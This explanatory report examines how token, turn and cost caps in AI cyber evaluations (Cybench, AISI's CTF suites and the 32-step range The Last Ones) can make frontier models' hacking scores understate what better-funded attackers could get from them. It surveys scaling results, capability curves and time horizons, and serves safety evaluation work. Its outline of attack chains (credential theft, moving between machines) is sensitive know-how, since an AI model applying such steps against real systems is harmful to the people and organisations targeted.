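# Do budget-capped capture-the-flag tests understate attackers who can spend more on inference?

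## What does a budget cap do to a hacking test?

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a security exercise in which a player must retrieve a hidden string, the flag. The organiser puts the flag where only an attack can reach it, such as in the database of a flawed website, inside a program the player must take apart, or in a weakly encrypted message. Security professionals use these challenges for training and contests. AI developers and government institutes now also give them to AI models, often before release, to gauge how well the models can hack.

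Evaluators normally cap the model's inference budget for each challenge. An attacker with access to the same model would set their own limit, perhaps a much higher one. If the model fails a challenge under a small cap but would have solved it under a larger one, the score understates the threat, and a developer may release the model with weaker safeguards than it needs.

The puzzles vary greatly in difficulty. *Cybench* (2024), a widely used public set of 40 professional-level challenges, lists how long each task took the first humans to solve it. Loot Stash took two minutes, and Flecks of Gold took more than six hours.

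### From a puzzle to a release decision

A model only produces text, so to attack anything it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. *Capture the Flags* (2026), which tests models on Cybench and on an easier set called InterCode, uses a common loop called ReAct. The model reads the task, reasons in writing and issues a command. The scaffold runs the command on an isolated computer and adds the output to the conversation, which the model reads before choosing its next step. The agent (model and scaffold together) has separate tools for running shell commands, running Python scripts and submitting flags. The loop ends when the agent submits the right flag, uses up its three submissions or hits a cap.

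A run is one attempt at a task from a fresh start. Because a model's output varies from run to run, evaluators repeat each task. *Capture the Flags* uses five runs per task. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by several governments' AI institutes that used ten. The score is the share of runs that find the flag.

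Developers weigh such results, along with other evidence, against thresholds of dangerous capability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), a model can reach the company's "Critical" cyber level in either of two ways. One is being able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra reached this level and that the company strengthened its protections in response. A puzzle score alone can't settle whether a model has reached such a level, but a misleading score can affect the judgment. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, worked with the security firm Irregular on AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), which gives the example of a model that might go from 5% success at 2M tokens to 30% at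 50M, enough to cross a threshold.

### What the caps count, and why evaluators set them

Inference is the running of a trained model. Its price depends on tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, so a token budget is a natural cap. The budget limits the total input, output and reasoning tokens an agent may use in one run. Reasoning tokens are those a model writes to work through a problem before it answers or acts.

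AISI's *Setting Limits*, a manual page for the institute's test software, describes several other limits. A turn limit counts calls to the model, while a message limit counts every message in the conversation, including tool replies. A time limit counts all elapsed time, and a working-time limit excludes waits, such as a queue for the model's server. A cost limit caps spending, calculated by multiplying tokens by their prices. Evaluators also cap how many flags an agent may submit in a run and how many runs it gets. Where one success is enough, they may report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs finds the flag. This choice affects the score because results can vary between runs. In the joint exercise, one model solved 45 of InterCode's 79 tasks in some runs but not others.

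The reason the manual gives for limits is that agents get stuck. A model may keep working on a task it has no realistic chance of solving, or start a command that never finishes, and without a cap the cost has no limit. Failed runs also cost more than successful ones. In one set of runs that Seah and colleagues examined, failed runs averaged 133 messages, compared with 28 for successful ones.

A single run is cheap even at a high cap. AISI put the average cost of a run at its 50M-token limit at around $10, and the most expensive run at under $60. The expense comes from repeating runs. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) draws on AISI data from 71 CTF challenges with five runs each. That makes 355 runs, or roughly $3,500 for one model at $10 a run. An evaluator who changes the prompt or the tools must pay for the runs again.

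Testers also cap budgets to keep results comparable over time. In a May 2026 post, AISI limits every model to 2.5M tokens per task when estimating its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate. AISI used the same limit for an April 2026 chart covering models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. If a new model had twenty times the budget of an old one, readers could not tell from the chart how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the larger budget.

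For years the caps also had little effect on results. Older models lost track of their progress, recovered badly from errors and planned poorly over long stretches, so a larger budget mostly led to longer failed attempts. According to AISI and Irregular, this changed in November 2025, and new models since then have made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size.

Some caps are less well justified. *Capture the Flags* limits each run to 200,000 tokens, partly for practicality and partly because that is well above what models had needed to solve the original challenges. The second reason is based only on challenges that models had already solved, so it doesn't indicate how many tokens an unsolved one would take.

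### Why caps in different units do not line up

At each turn, the scaffold normally resends the whole conversation to the model, and total-token counting includes all of it as input again. If every turn adds 2,000 tokens, the conversation holds 100,000 tokens after 50 turns, but the running total is 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or about 2.55M. Doubling the number of turns to 100 roughly quadruples the running total, to about 10.1M.

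Token use grows similarly steeply in real runs. McFadyen and colleagues converted the turn limits of SWE-Bench Pro, a software-engineering test, into tokens based on how many their own agents had used by each limit. Fifty turns came to about 473,000 tokens and 250 turns to about 16M, so five times the turns used about 34 times the tokens. Context compaction, which replaces earlier parts of a long run with a summary so that the run can continue, slows this growth. In their main experiment, it began whenever the conversation passed 130,000 tokens.

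The scaffold also affects how much work an agent can do under a given token cap. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) compares five scaffolds whose opening prompts run from about 1,700 to 26,600 tokens. If the opening prompt were sent again at each of 50 turns, the longest would use 1.33M tokens, more than half of a 2.5M cap, while the shortest would use 85,000.

Agents under the same turn cap can still use very different amounts of inference. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) ran ten agents on ten CTF challenges under an interaction limit, and most averaged between 40 and 60 actions. Their token use ranged from 8.8M to 58.1M, and the agents that used more tokens did not reliably do better.

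The cost of a run doesn't closely follow either count, because providers charge less for input that they have recently processed and stored. The sample price list in AISI's manual lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $10 per million output tokens and $0.10 per million tokens of stored input, so two runs with the same token total can have very different bills. AISI's software lets evaluators count only output tokens, or weight input at a fraction of output, which is closer to cost. Because evaluators can count tokens differently, a "500K limit" in one report may be several times looser than in another.

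Clock time depends on server speed and on how long the tools take to run. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a test of code-breaking, gives its agents two hours per task, and sixteen in a follow-up. A program that searches for a key can use up most of those hours while the model writes almost nothing. *AlphaDiana* (2026) found that on competition mathematics, one scaffold used 24.6% fewer output tokens than the plain model but took 49.6% longer.

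Conversion would be easier if evaluators always stated their limits. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 model cards, papers, leaderboards and announcements and counted how many left out each limit. These sources report results on seven benchmarks, two of them in cybersecurity.

| Limit | What it counts | Sources that do not state it |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Tokens used in one run | 69% |
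| Turn cap | Calls to the model in one run | 93% |
| Time cap | Elapsed time | 77% |
| Cost cap | Money | 93% |
| Submissions | Answers allowed within one run | 46% |
| Runs per task | Independent attempts | 56% |

Some of these gaps are harmless, since a source may not report a turn cap because it had none. The missing token budgets are harder to excuse. *CT0* (2026), a paper from the developers of a cybersecurity model, argues that a Cybench score without a budget "measures the budget as much as the model", and that a best-of-k score should not be compared directly with a single-attempt one. Both points are right, although the developers have their own scores to defend.

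### Two senses of "understate"

The claim that capped tests understate the danger can mean two things. The first is that the same model would score higher on the same challenges with a larger budget. An evaluator can check this directly by raising the cap and rerunning the test.

The test may also understate what a real attacker would achieve with the model. Raising the cap cannot settle whether it does, because attackers differ from test agents in many ways besides budget. Attackers choose their own tools and targets, can step in when the model stalls, and may face defenders who respond.

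AISI's posts bear on both the claim about the score and the claim about the attacker. AISI says its 2.5M-token limit understates what frontier models can do. It also notes that its tasks cover only some of the capabilities relevant to real attacks, and that even expert-level CTFs test specific skills in isolation, whereas a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines.

A CTF score could overstate or understate what an attacker can do. A model that solves isolated puzzles may fail to string them together into an attack, in which case its score overstates the attacker's ability. But *CryptanalysisBench* suggests that modest human help at the last stage of an attack could raise results well beyond the benchmark's own ceiling. Evidence that scores rise with spending therefore supports the claim that budget caps understate scores, but the claim that they understate attackers needs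 a separate argument.

### Censored runs and the capability curve

When a run hits a limit, AISI's software still scores it, nearly always as incorrect, whether the model could not solve the task or just needed a larger budget. Statisticians call such a run censored, meaning that the cap ended it before it succeeded. The evaluator learns only that the budget it needed, if any would have been enough, is above the cap. Runs on longer tasks are more likely to be censored, since the tokens an agent needs tend to grow with the time a human would take, as AISI found in July 2026.

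Some runs that hit a budget cap are close to success, while others have stalled. Seah and colleagues tested two open-source models, Models E and F, on Cybench. Model E hit the 2.5M-token cap in about 81% of its failures, but doubling the cap to 5M barely changed its success rate because it had been spending tokens without making progress. Model F usually called a tool for giving up long before the limit, and hit the cap in only 19% of its failures. In *CryptanalysisBench*, by contrast, most of the tasks that the agent failed in two hours and solved in sixteen were ones where the shorter run had already found the weakness but lacked the time to finish the attack. The share of runs that hit the cap is therefore not enough to distinguish stalled runs from those close to success.

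A capability curve, which plots success rate against the budget allowed, shows more. McFadyen and colleagues define it run by run. For a CTF, a run counts as 0 at every budget below the token count at which it first succeeds, and as 1 from that count onwards. A run that never succeeds counts as 0 throughout. The height of the curve at a budget t is the mean of these values over all the runs:

S(t) = (number of runs solved within t tokens) / (number of runs)

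The evaluator can therefore draw the whole curve from a single set of long runs, without repeating the test at each smaller cap. Seah and colleagues used the same rule to simulate caps from 10,000 to 5M tokens. The method assumes that an agent would have behaved the same way under a smaller cap, which may not hold if the agent knows its budget and paces itself. The curve never falls, so time wasted after a wrong turn shows up as a flat stretch.

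How flat the curve is at its right-hand end matters most for an attacker with more to spend. McFadyen and colleagues measure this by comparing the score at the cap with the score at half the cap:

growth at the cap = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log10(2)

Here y is the height of the curve in percentage points. Dividing by log10(2), about 0.301, converts the gain from one doubling of tokens into the gain per tenfold increase. They call remaining growth weak if it is under 1 point per tenfold increase, and say this threshold is a descriptive convention.

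In an invented example, an agent attempts one challenge five times. Three attempts succeed, after 0.8M, 3M and 12M tokens, and the other two have still not succeeded at 50M.

| Cap | Runs solved | Censored runs | Score | Growth at the cap (points per tenfold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5M | 1 | 4 | 20% | 0 |
| 10M | 2 | 3 | 40% | 0 |
| 20M | 3 | 2 | 60% | 66 |
| 50M | 3 | 2 | 60% | 0 |

The same agent on the same challenge scores 20%, 40% or 60% depending on the cap. At a cap of 50M tokens, the growth measure is zero, though two runs used their whole budget and might have succeeded with more. It is also zero at 2.5M, even though the score later tripled. With so few runs, the measure jumps between 0 and 66 depending on whether a success falls within the last doubling of the budget. If each of the two unsolved runs had an even chance of success between 25M and 50M tokens, there would still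 be a one-in-four chance that both failed and the curve ended flat.

More runs make the measure steadier. Across the 355 runs of the AISI suite, one extra success in the last doubling adds about 0.28 points to the score, or 0.94 points per tenfold increase, which is just under the line for weak growth. Two extra successes put a model clearly over it. But a large sample does not remove every false plateau. If a hidden turn cap or timeout stops the runs before they use up their token budget, the curve goes flat at that point, however large the budget is. McFadyen and colleagues warn that some apparent plateaus have this cause.

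## How much do cyber scores rise when the cap is raised?

In their March 2026 experiment, AISI and Irregular each tested frontier models released before and during November 2025 on a subset of their private cyber tasks. AISI allowed up to 50M tokens per run, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. Both older and newer models succeeded substantially more often with larger budgets, though the newer ones made more use of the extra tokens.

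Both organisations used context compaction or something close to it, without which the experiment would hardly have worked. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. An agent that adds 2,000 tokens per turn would fill a 200,000-token window after 100 turns. By then it would have used about 10.1M tokens in total, because each turn processes the whole conversation again. Unless the scaffold shortens the conversation, the run has to end there, and raising the cap from 10M to 50M would make almost no difference.

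Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10M to 50M tokens. Those tasks would have looked impossible under a 10M cap, which is already four times the 2.5M that AISI uses for its long-term comparisons. The 8% counts tasks, so the average score did not necessarily rise by eight points. If one run in five solved each of those tasks, they would add only 1.6 points to the average, though extra successes on tasks that the models could already solve some of the time would raise it further.

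AISI also found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling of tokens added about the same number of percentage points:

success rate ≈ a + b × log2(B)

Here B is the token budget, b is the gain from one doubling, and a sets the height of the line. In the post's example, a model might go from 5% at 2M tokens to 30% at 50M. The budget grows 25-fold, or about 4.6 doublings, so b is about 5.4 percentage points. If the line continued, the model would reach about 35% at 100M tokens, 41% at 200M and 46% at 400M.

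Doubling the cap on such a model would raise its score by about five points, which an evaluator with few runs might attribute to chance. An attacker who used ten times the budget would gain about 18 points. This relation can't hold indefinitely as budgets grow, since no success rate can exceed 100%, and the experiment provides no evidence about budgets above 50M.

AISI and Irregular say they ran enough attempts to show that success rises with budget, but too few to estimate the true success rates precisely, and they warn that the curves and plateaus could shift with a larger sample. They also say they could not determine how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the scaffold. Models with the same type of scaffold differed in how well they used a large budget, which suggests that the model matters, but a better or worse method of compaction might have changed the results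 for all of them. The 8% also depends on the mix of tasks. A suite of very easy and nearly impossible challenges would show little gain from a larger budget, because few tasks would both need a longer run and be solvable with one.

### Ten models on 71 challenges

In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues published capability curves for a wider range of models. The 71 CTF challenges cover common attacking skills such as web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Ten models, from OpenAI's o3 of April 2025 to Claude Mythos Preview of April 2026, attempted each challenge five times under a cap of 50M tokens. All ten were still improving when they reached the cap.

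Under the paper's growth measure, two successes between 25M and 50M tokens, out of 355 runs, are enough for a model to count as "still improving". The result therefore shows that every model's scores were still rising, but not that any model had much left to gain. A chance success or two is a poor explanation for the rise in all ten models, which come from two companies.

The paper gives firmer numbers for five tests outside cybersecurity, in a table that omits the CTFs and shows the gains from raising a typical published budget to a much larger one. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1M to 10M tokens added 11.7 points on average. On SWE-Bench Pro, the software-engineering test, going from about 16M to 30M added 0.3 points. HealthBench, a medical test, also gained only 0.3 points, even though the budget rose from 16,000 tokens to 10M. Since larger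 budgets barely raised some of these scores, the rising CTF curves reflect the cyber tasks rather than the method.

McFadyen and colleagues took their CTF results from earlier AISI work, which used a different set of models and a similar but not identical procedure. In their controlled main experiment, six models faced five other tests with the same scaffold and prompts. On each test, the team compared runs in which the agent learned whether its answer was right with runs in which it did not. In the CTF runs, the agent always learned whether it had completed the task. The team therefore plotted the CTF data but left them out of its analysis of feedback. It is unknown how much of the late gain on CTFs depends on being told that a submitted flag was wrong.

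McFadyen and colleagues work mainly at AISI and cite the March post as one source of their CTF data, so the CTF curves are also not an independent check on the March experiment. Irregular's results are better evidence that the effect isn't specific to one institute's challenges, because Irregular used its own tasks and counted turns instead of tokens.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) kept the limit of 2.5M tokens for the two easier levels of its CTF suite and allowed 50M for the two harder ones. With 50M tokens, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its runs at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

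A footnote in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) compares results with and without a token cap on the suite's six tasks that AISI estimates would take a human expert more than eight hours. Under a cap of 2.5M tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt. Without the cap, it also solved the sixth on every attempt. Mythos Preview had already solved all six on every attempt within 2.5M tokens, so a larger budget could not have raised its score on them. Differences in how many tasks models already solve well within a cap are one reason why raising it can matter a lot for one model and not at all for another.

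### A 32-step attack with up to 100M tokens

A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent must chain together many steps of an attack. AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a company network, and the agent's goal is to steal data from a protected internal database. This requires surveying the network, exploiting weaknesses, stealing login details, moving between machines and reverse-engineering programs. The attack has 32 steps, and the score is the number the agent completes.

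AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (March 2026) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on this range and on a seven-step attack against an industrial control system. Progress grew with the logarithm of the token budget, as it had on AISI's isolated tasks, and the researchers saw no plateau. Raising the budget from 10M to 100M tokens increased progress by up to 59%, which the researchers say requires no particular technical skill from the operator.

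The 59% must be a relative increase. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps at 10M tokens, and 59% more than that is 15.6, close to the average of 16 that AISI reported for the same model in April. An increase of 59 percentage points would add 19 steps, for an average of almost 29, but the best single run in the March study completed 22. For Opus 4.6, raising the token budget tenfold added about six steps out of 32. The 59% was the largest gain, so other models gained less.

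Six steps is still a large effect for this range. With the budget fixed at 10M tokens, the average rose by about eight steps over eighteen months of new models, from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Raising Opus 4.6's budget tenfold therefore added roughly three-quarters as many steps as all those model releases had at 10M.

Some steps take much more work than others, however. The best run completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack (43%). Progress that is steady when measured in steps may therefore slow down when measured in expert hours.

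The 14-hour figure is uncertain. In April, AISI estimated that humans would take 20 hours to complete the same 32-step range. The difference doesn't affect the models' scores, which count steps, but it does affect any conversion of steps into hours of human work.

Larger budgets helped less on the industrial range. The most recent models in the March study averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got past the third.

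### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones from start to finish. In AISI's April tests, it did so in 3 of 10 runs capped at 100M tokens and averaged 22 steps, as many as the best single run in the March study. Its performance was still improving at 100M tokens, and AISI expected it to improve further with a larger budget.

McFadyen and colleagues reached a different result in June. On their measure, Mythos Preview had stopped improving by 100M tokens, at a high level but short of completing all 32 steps. The most likely explanation is that they used a different checkpoint, which is a version of a model saved at some point in its development. Anthropic gave AISI two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, and the June paper uses a later one than the April report describes.

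The later checkpoint was stronger. In May, AISI reported that this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. With only ten runs each, chance could account for much of that difference, but the checkpoint was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range, which it completed in 3 of 10 runs.

A stronger model can produce a flatter curve simply because more of its runs complete all 32 steps, after which extra tokens can't raise their scores. If six runs in ten finish the attack, only the other four can raise the average further. The earlier checkpoint had more unfinished runs, so it had more room to improve. Such a plateau is weak evidence of whether the model could use a larger budget on a longer or harder attack.

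The classification is also fragile. McFadyen and colleagues had five runs for each model on The Last Ones, or 160 steps in total, so one additional step in one run raises the average by 0.625 percentage points. If that step comes in the last doubling, between 50M and 100M tokens, measured growth is about 2.1 points per tenfold increase in tokens, twice the threshold for weak growth. If all five runs are full length, a plateau therefore means that none of them completed another step after 50M tokens. A single late step would have put Mythos Preview among the models that were still improving.

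Three of the five models that the June paper tested on this range were still improving at 100M tokens, but one late step is also enough to make a model appear to be still improving. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, levelled off at a low score, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability.

The change of checkpoint may not explain all of the disagreement. When AISI published the later checkpoint's results in May, it wrote that performance on its ranges would likely still improve beyond 100M tokens, especially for recent models, though this was a judgement about several models rather than a measurement of this one. Late progress can also show up in a set of ten runs but, by chance, not in a set of five.

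The number of runs also affects some of the older curves. In the April chart, AISI used fifteen runs up to 10M tokens for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and Sonnet 4.5, but only five beyond that, up to 100M. If those five were unusually good or bad, the curve would shift at 10M for reasons unrelated to the budget. Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had ten runs over the whole range, so their curves are more reliable.

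### Imposing a lower budget after the run

An evaluator can also study a cap by lowering it after the fact. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) worked out which completed Cybench runs would still have succeeded with less money. They gave each model three runs per challenge on a 39-challenge version of the benchmark, normally with a cap of $2.10 per run. The agents could run shell commands and Python scripts and had three chances to submit a flag.

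The team replayed the spending records of runs from May and June 2026 and counted a run as a failure if the agent had spent more than $0.80 on the model before it found the flag. The table gives the results for the four models in this comparison. The last column converts the percentages into numbers of runs.

| Model | Cap on the original run | Success within $0.80 | Success in the full run | Gain in points (95% interval) | Extra runs solved |
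|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 (0.0 to 6.0) | 3 of 117 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 (10.3 to 29.1) | 22 of 117 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $2.10 | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 (4.3 to 17.1) | 12 of 117 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | $0.75 | 43.9% | 43.9% | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.0) | 0 of 114 |

Models vary widely in how much they gain from a higher cap. Going from $0.80 to $2.10 is about 1.4 doublings, so Opus 4.8 gained around 13.5 points per doubling and GPT-5.5 gained less than two. The lower cap would also have distorted comparisons between models. DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, leads Opus 4.8 by about 20 points at $0.80 but by only 12 with the full budget.

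Neither of the two small gains shows that a model can't benefit from a larger budget. DeepSeek v4 Pro could not have gained anything, because its original runs stopped at $0.75, below the replay level. Kassianik and colleagues note this themselves.

GPT-5.5 had almost no room to improve. It captured the flag in 110 of its 117 runs, and the paper classifies the other seven as refusals, in which the model or its provider declined to continue. A larger budget would not have helped in those seven runs unless it also overcame the refusals. Cybench has been public since 2024, so GPT-5.5 may also have seen some solutions in training, which would let it finish quickly and cheaply. The team checked for this contamination on its other benchmark but not on Cybench.

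Models also use their budgets differently. DeepSeek v4 Flash averaged about 145 tool calls per run, compared with 21 for GPT-5.5. Most models found nearly all their flags within about 50 calls, but DeepSeek v4 Flash was still finding flags after more than 800. A low cap on turns would penalise a model that makes many cheap attempts much more than one that succeeds with a few good ones.

### What a replay can and cannot show

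The replay compares each run with itself, so the model, scaffold, challenge and agent's random choices stay the same and only the cutoff changes. Comparing separate runs would add noise. For example, Opus 4.8 scored 74.4% in June and 76.2% in July under the same $2.10 cap, a difference almost as large as the whole gain for GPT-5.5.

Kassianik and colleagues did not tell the agents about their cost or token budgets, so it is safer here than in many tests to assume that an agent would have acted the same way under a smaller cap. A real attacker could tell the model its budget, and the model might then plan differently, but the replay cannot capture that.

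The more serious limit is that a replay can only estimate scores at budgets below the original one. It shows what an evaluator would have missed by stopping at $0.80, but not what the evaluator did miss by stopping at $2.10. AISI's runs with a 50M-token cap cost about $10 on average, nearly five times as much. Opus 4.8's gain of 18.8 points therefore covers only a narrow range of fairly small budgets, and its score was still rising at $2.10.

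Kassianik and colleagues calculated the table's intervals with a bootstrap, which redraws the 39 challenges at random, with repeats, and recalculates the gain each time. In a replay, extra budget can add successes but never remove one, so the gain can't be negative. An interval that stays above zero, as it does for Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek v4 Flash, therefore mainly indicates that the late successes came from several different challenges. GPT-5.5's interval starts at zero because its three late successes come from at most three challenges, and a random redraw can easily leave out all of them. The team calls the intervals descriptive checks and does not claim that they apply to CTF challenges in general.

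The curves from McFadyen and colleagues use the same basic method as the replay and have the same main strength and limit. They can show precisely what a 2.5M or 10M cap would have hidden in those runs, but any claim about budgets above 50M is an extrapolation.

Kassianik and colleagues raised a cap directly in one case, on a defensive benchmark in which the agent searches security logs to reconstruct an intrusion. Doubling the budget of DeepSeek v4 Flash from $2.10 to $4.20 moved its score from 73.0% to 73.9%. The two budgets were tested in separate sets of runs. The interval for the difference ranges from a loss of 4.9 points to a gain of 6.9, so the result is compatible with no effect or with a moderate one.

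Each run on the defensive benchmark also had a limit of 250 messages, which makes the comparison even harder to interpret. DeepSeek v4 Flash hit that limit in 8 of 93 runs with the smaller budget and in 14 of 93 with the larger one, and more money could not extend those runs. The team therefore has good reason to call the effect of the larger budget inconclusive, and the small gain is weak evidence that defensive work responds less to spending than attacks do.

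On Cybench, Seah and colleagues also found that doubling the token cap raised the open-source Model E's score only slightly. On nearly the same challenges, Opus 4.8 gained almost 19 points from a budget 2.6 times as large. The two studies used different scaffolds and measured budgets in different units, so the comparison is rough. But the gap is wide enough that an evaluator can't use the effect of a cap on one model to correct another model's score.

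## Does a cap hide the hardest tasks and the newest models most?

Agents tend to need more tokens for tasks that take a skilled human longer, so a cap doesn't affect all tasks equally. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared the time a skilled human needs for each task with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve it. The comparison covers 11 models released between April 2025 and April 2026 on 78 of AISI's CTF challenges, and 20 models released between March 2023 and December 2025 on 211 software tasks from METR, a research non-profit.

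Agents often waste tokens on dead ends, and may waste more on long tasks. Looking only at the successful run that used the fewest tokens removes much of this waste, but the pattern remained. AISI takes this as a sign that the work itself requires a minimum number of tokens, though that minimum may change as models improve.

A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. Suppose a ten-minute task needs at least 100,000 tokens and a ten-hour task needs at least 6 million. Under a cap of 2.5 million tokens, an agent can use 25 times the minimum on the ten-minute task, which leaves room for mistakes, but even a flawless run on the ten-hour task would hit the cap before finishing.

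Using the cheapest success biases the relation in both directions. Many agents solve the short tasks, so the minimum for each comes from many runs and is more likely to reflect a lucky one, which makes the relation look steeper than it is. But the data include only tasks that some agent solved within its cap, so the most expensive successes are missing, which makes the relation look flatter. The human times are also rough. By May, AISI had timed experts on over a third of its CTF tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

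### How fast does the token requirement grow?

AISI describes the relation as a power law:

tokens needed ≈ c × T^α

T is human time and c is a constant. The fitted exponent α is roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so doubling the length of a task multiplies the tokens needed by about 1.6 to 2. As an illustration, AISI says an agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for week-long work.

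The illustration is inconsistent with the exponent. A 40-hour working week is 2,400 minutes, so a week-long task would need 2,400 times as many tokens as a one-minute task with an exponent of 1.0, and about 230 times as many with 0.7. Going from thousands to billions of tokens is a factor of about a million, which requires an exponent of about 1.8. Even counting all 168 hours of the week, the exponent would need to be 1.5.

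AISI's other cyber results are closer to the fitted exponent. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the suite's tasks of more than eight hours within 2.5M tokens, or at most about 310,000 tokens per human hour. No model completed the 20-hour range The Last Ones with a budget below 30M tokens, or 1.5M per hour. At that rate, a 40-hour task would need about 60M tokens, far short of billions. The best support for the illustration comes from MirrorCode, a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model used up to a billion tokens there on work that would take an engineer weeks, though it may have needed far fewer.

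Doubling the number of turns can quadruple the token total, so an exponent of 1.0 or less suggests that context compaction keeps the totals down, or that agents need relatively few extra turns as the human hours grow.

*Think Fast* (2026) provides a separate estimate by measuring what models can solve without writing out any reasoning. It gives each model two horizons, one in human time and one in the number of reasoning tokens that OpenAI's o3-mini used on the same problems. Across models, the two horizons are closely related, with a slope of about 0.85 on logarithmic scales, and the researchers infer that the tokens needed grow faster than human time. If the slope describes time as a function of tokens, tokens grow as time to the power of about 1.2.

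The trends over the years suggest the opposite, since the time horizon doubled every 373 days and the token horizon only every 437. The researchers attribute this to the two frontiers being made up of partly different models. The problems are also short. The best models' horizon is just over three minutes, or about 1,500 reasoning tokens, so the result is weak evidence about hacking tasks that last hours.

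### What a twenty-fold budget does to a time horizon

To estimate a horizon, AISI fits a logistic curve to a model's success rates on tasks of different lengths. In its standard form, the curve is

p(T) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b × log2 T))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time T, a sets the height of the curve, and b determines how steeply p falls each time T doubles. The 80% horizon is the value of T at which p equals 0.8. AISI counts a success only if it came within the chosen budget, so each budget gives a different curve and a different horizon.

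For one recent frontier model, raising the budget from 2.5M to 50M tokens moved the 80% horizon from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. At the current frontier, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. A budget 20 times as large therefore bought a horizon six or seven times as long:

log(6) / log(20) ≈ 0.60 and log(7) / log(20) ≈ 0.65

The horizon therefore grew roughly as the budget to the power of 0.6 to 0.65, much more slowly than the token floor alone would suggest. If tokens were the only limit, and the tokens needed grew as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, a 20-fold budget would make the horizon 20 to about 70 times longer.

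The gap is not necessarily a contradiction. The token floor is based on the fewest tokens any agent used to succeed, while an 80% horizon requires one model to succeed in four runs out of five, including runs in which it wastes many tokens on mistakes. Models also fail long tasks for reasons that a larger budget doesn't fix, so the cap accounts for only part of their difficulty with these tasks.

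A seven-fold increase in the horizon also sounds larger than the change in success rates behind it. When success falls only slowly with task length, the horizon is very sensitive to changes in success rate. For example, if b is 0.5 (a value chosen for illustration), raising a model's success rate on a given task from 50% to 80% would increase its horizon about seven-fold.

The 14-hour figure is also an extrapolation if the suite has not changed much since May, when its longest task was 12 hours. AISI wrote in May that without the 2.5M cap, success rates were too high for it to calculate horizons. Its July estimates used a penalised fit, which discourages extreme values of a and b. Such a fit can give a finite estimate even when a model solves nearly every task, but the estimate then depends partly on the penalty.

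### A second study finds a similar effect

Lyptus Research has made a similar comparison with mostly public tasks. Peters, in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, describes Lyptus as an Australian non-profit research group whose study extends METR's method to offensive cybersecurity. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 452* that the researchers drew on seven existing benchmarks, including Cybench and InterCode, and that ten security professionals calibrated the time estimates for 291 tasks.

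GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours with 2M tokens per task and 10.5 hours with 10M, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The table lists this result beside AISI's.

| Result | Success rate | Budget | Horizon | Horizon grows as budget to the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, one recent model | 80% | 2.5M to 50M | 40 minutes to 4 hours | 0.60 |
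| AISI, current frontier | 80% | 2.5M to 50M | 2 to 14 hours | 0.65 |
| Lyptus, GPT-5.3 Codex | 50% | 2M to 10M | 3.1 to 10.5 hours | 0.76 |

The Lyptus figure may reflect the model's second chance at failed tasks as well as its larger budget. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the study, indicates that the researchers reran only the tasks that the model had failed at 2M tokens.

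A second attempt can lengthen a horizon even if the budget stays the same. If a model solves a task in 29% of independent runs, it has about a 50% chance of solving it at least once in two. The 50% horizon would then extend to tasks that a single run solves only 29% of the time. The effect would be smaller if the model tends to fail the same tasks every time. Without a rerun at 2M tokens, there is no way to separate the effect of the second attempt from that of the larger budget, so the 0.76 is best read as an upper estimate of the budget's effect.

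### Why the measured pace of progress changes

A cap can also affect how fast models appear to improve. If a larger budget multiplied every model's horizon by seven, the horizons would all be longer but would double just as quickly. The pace changes only if newer models gain more than older ones.

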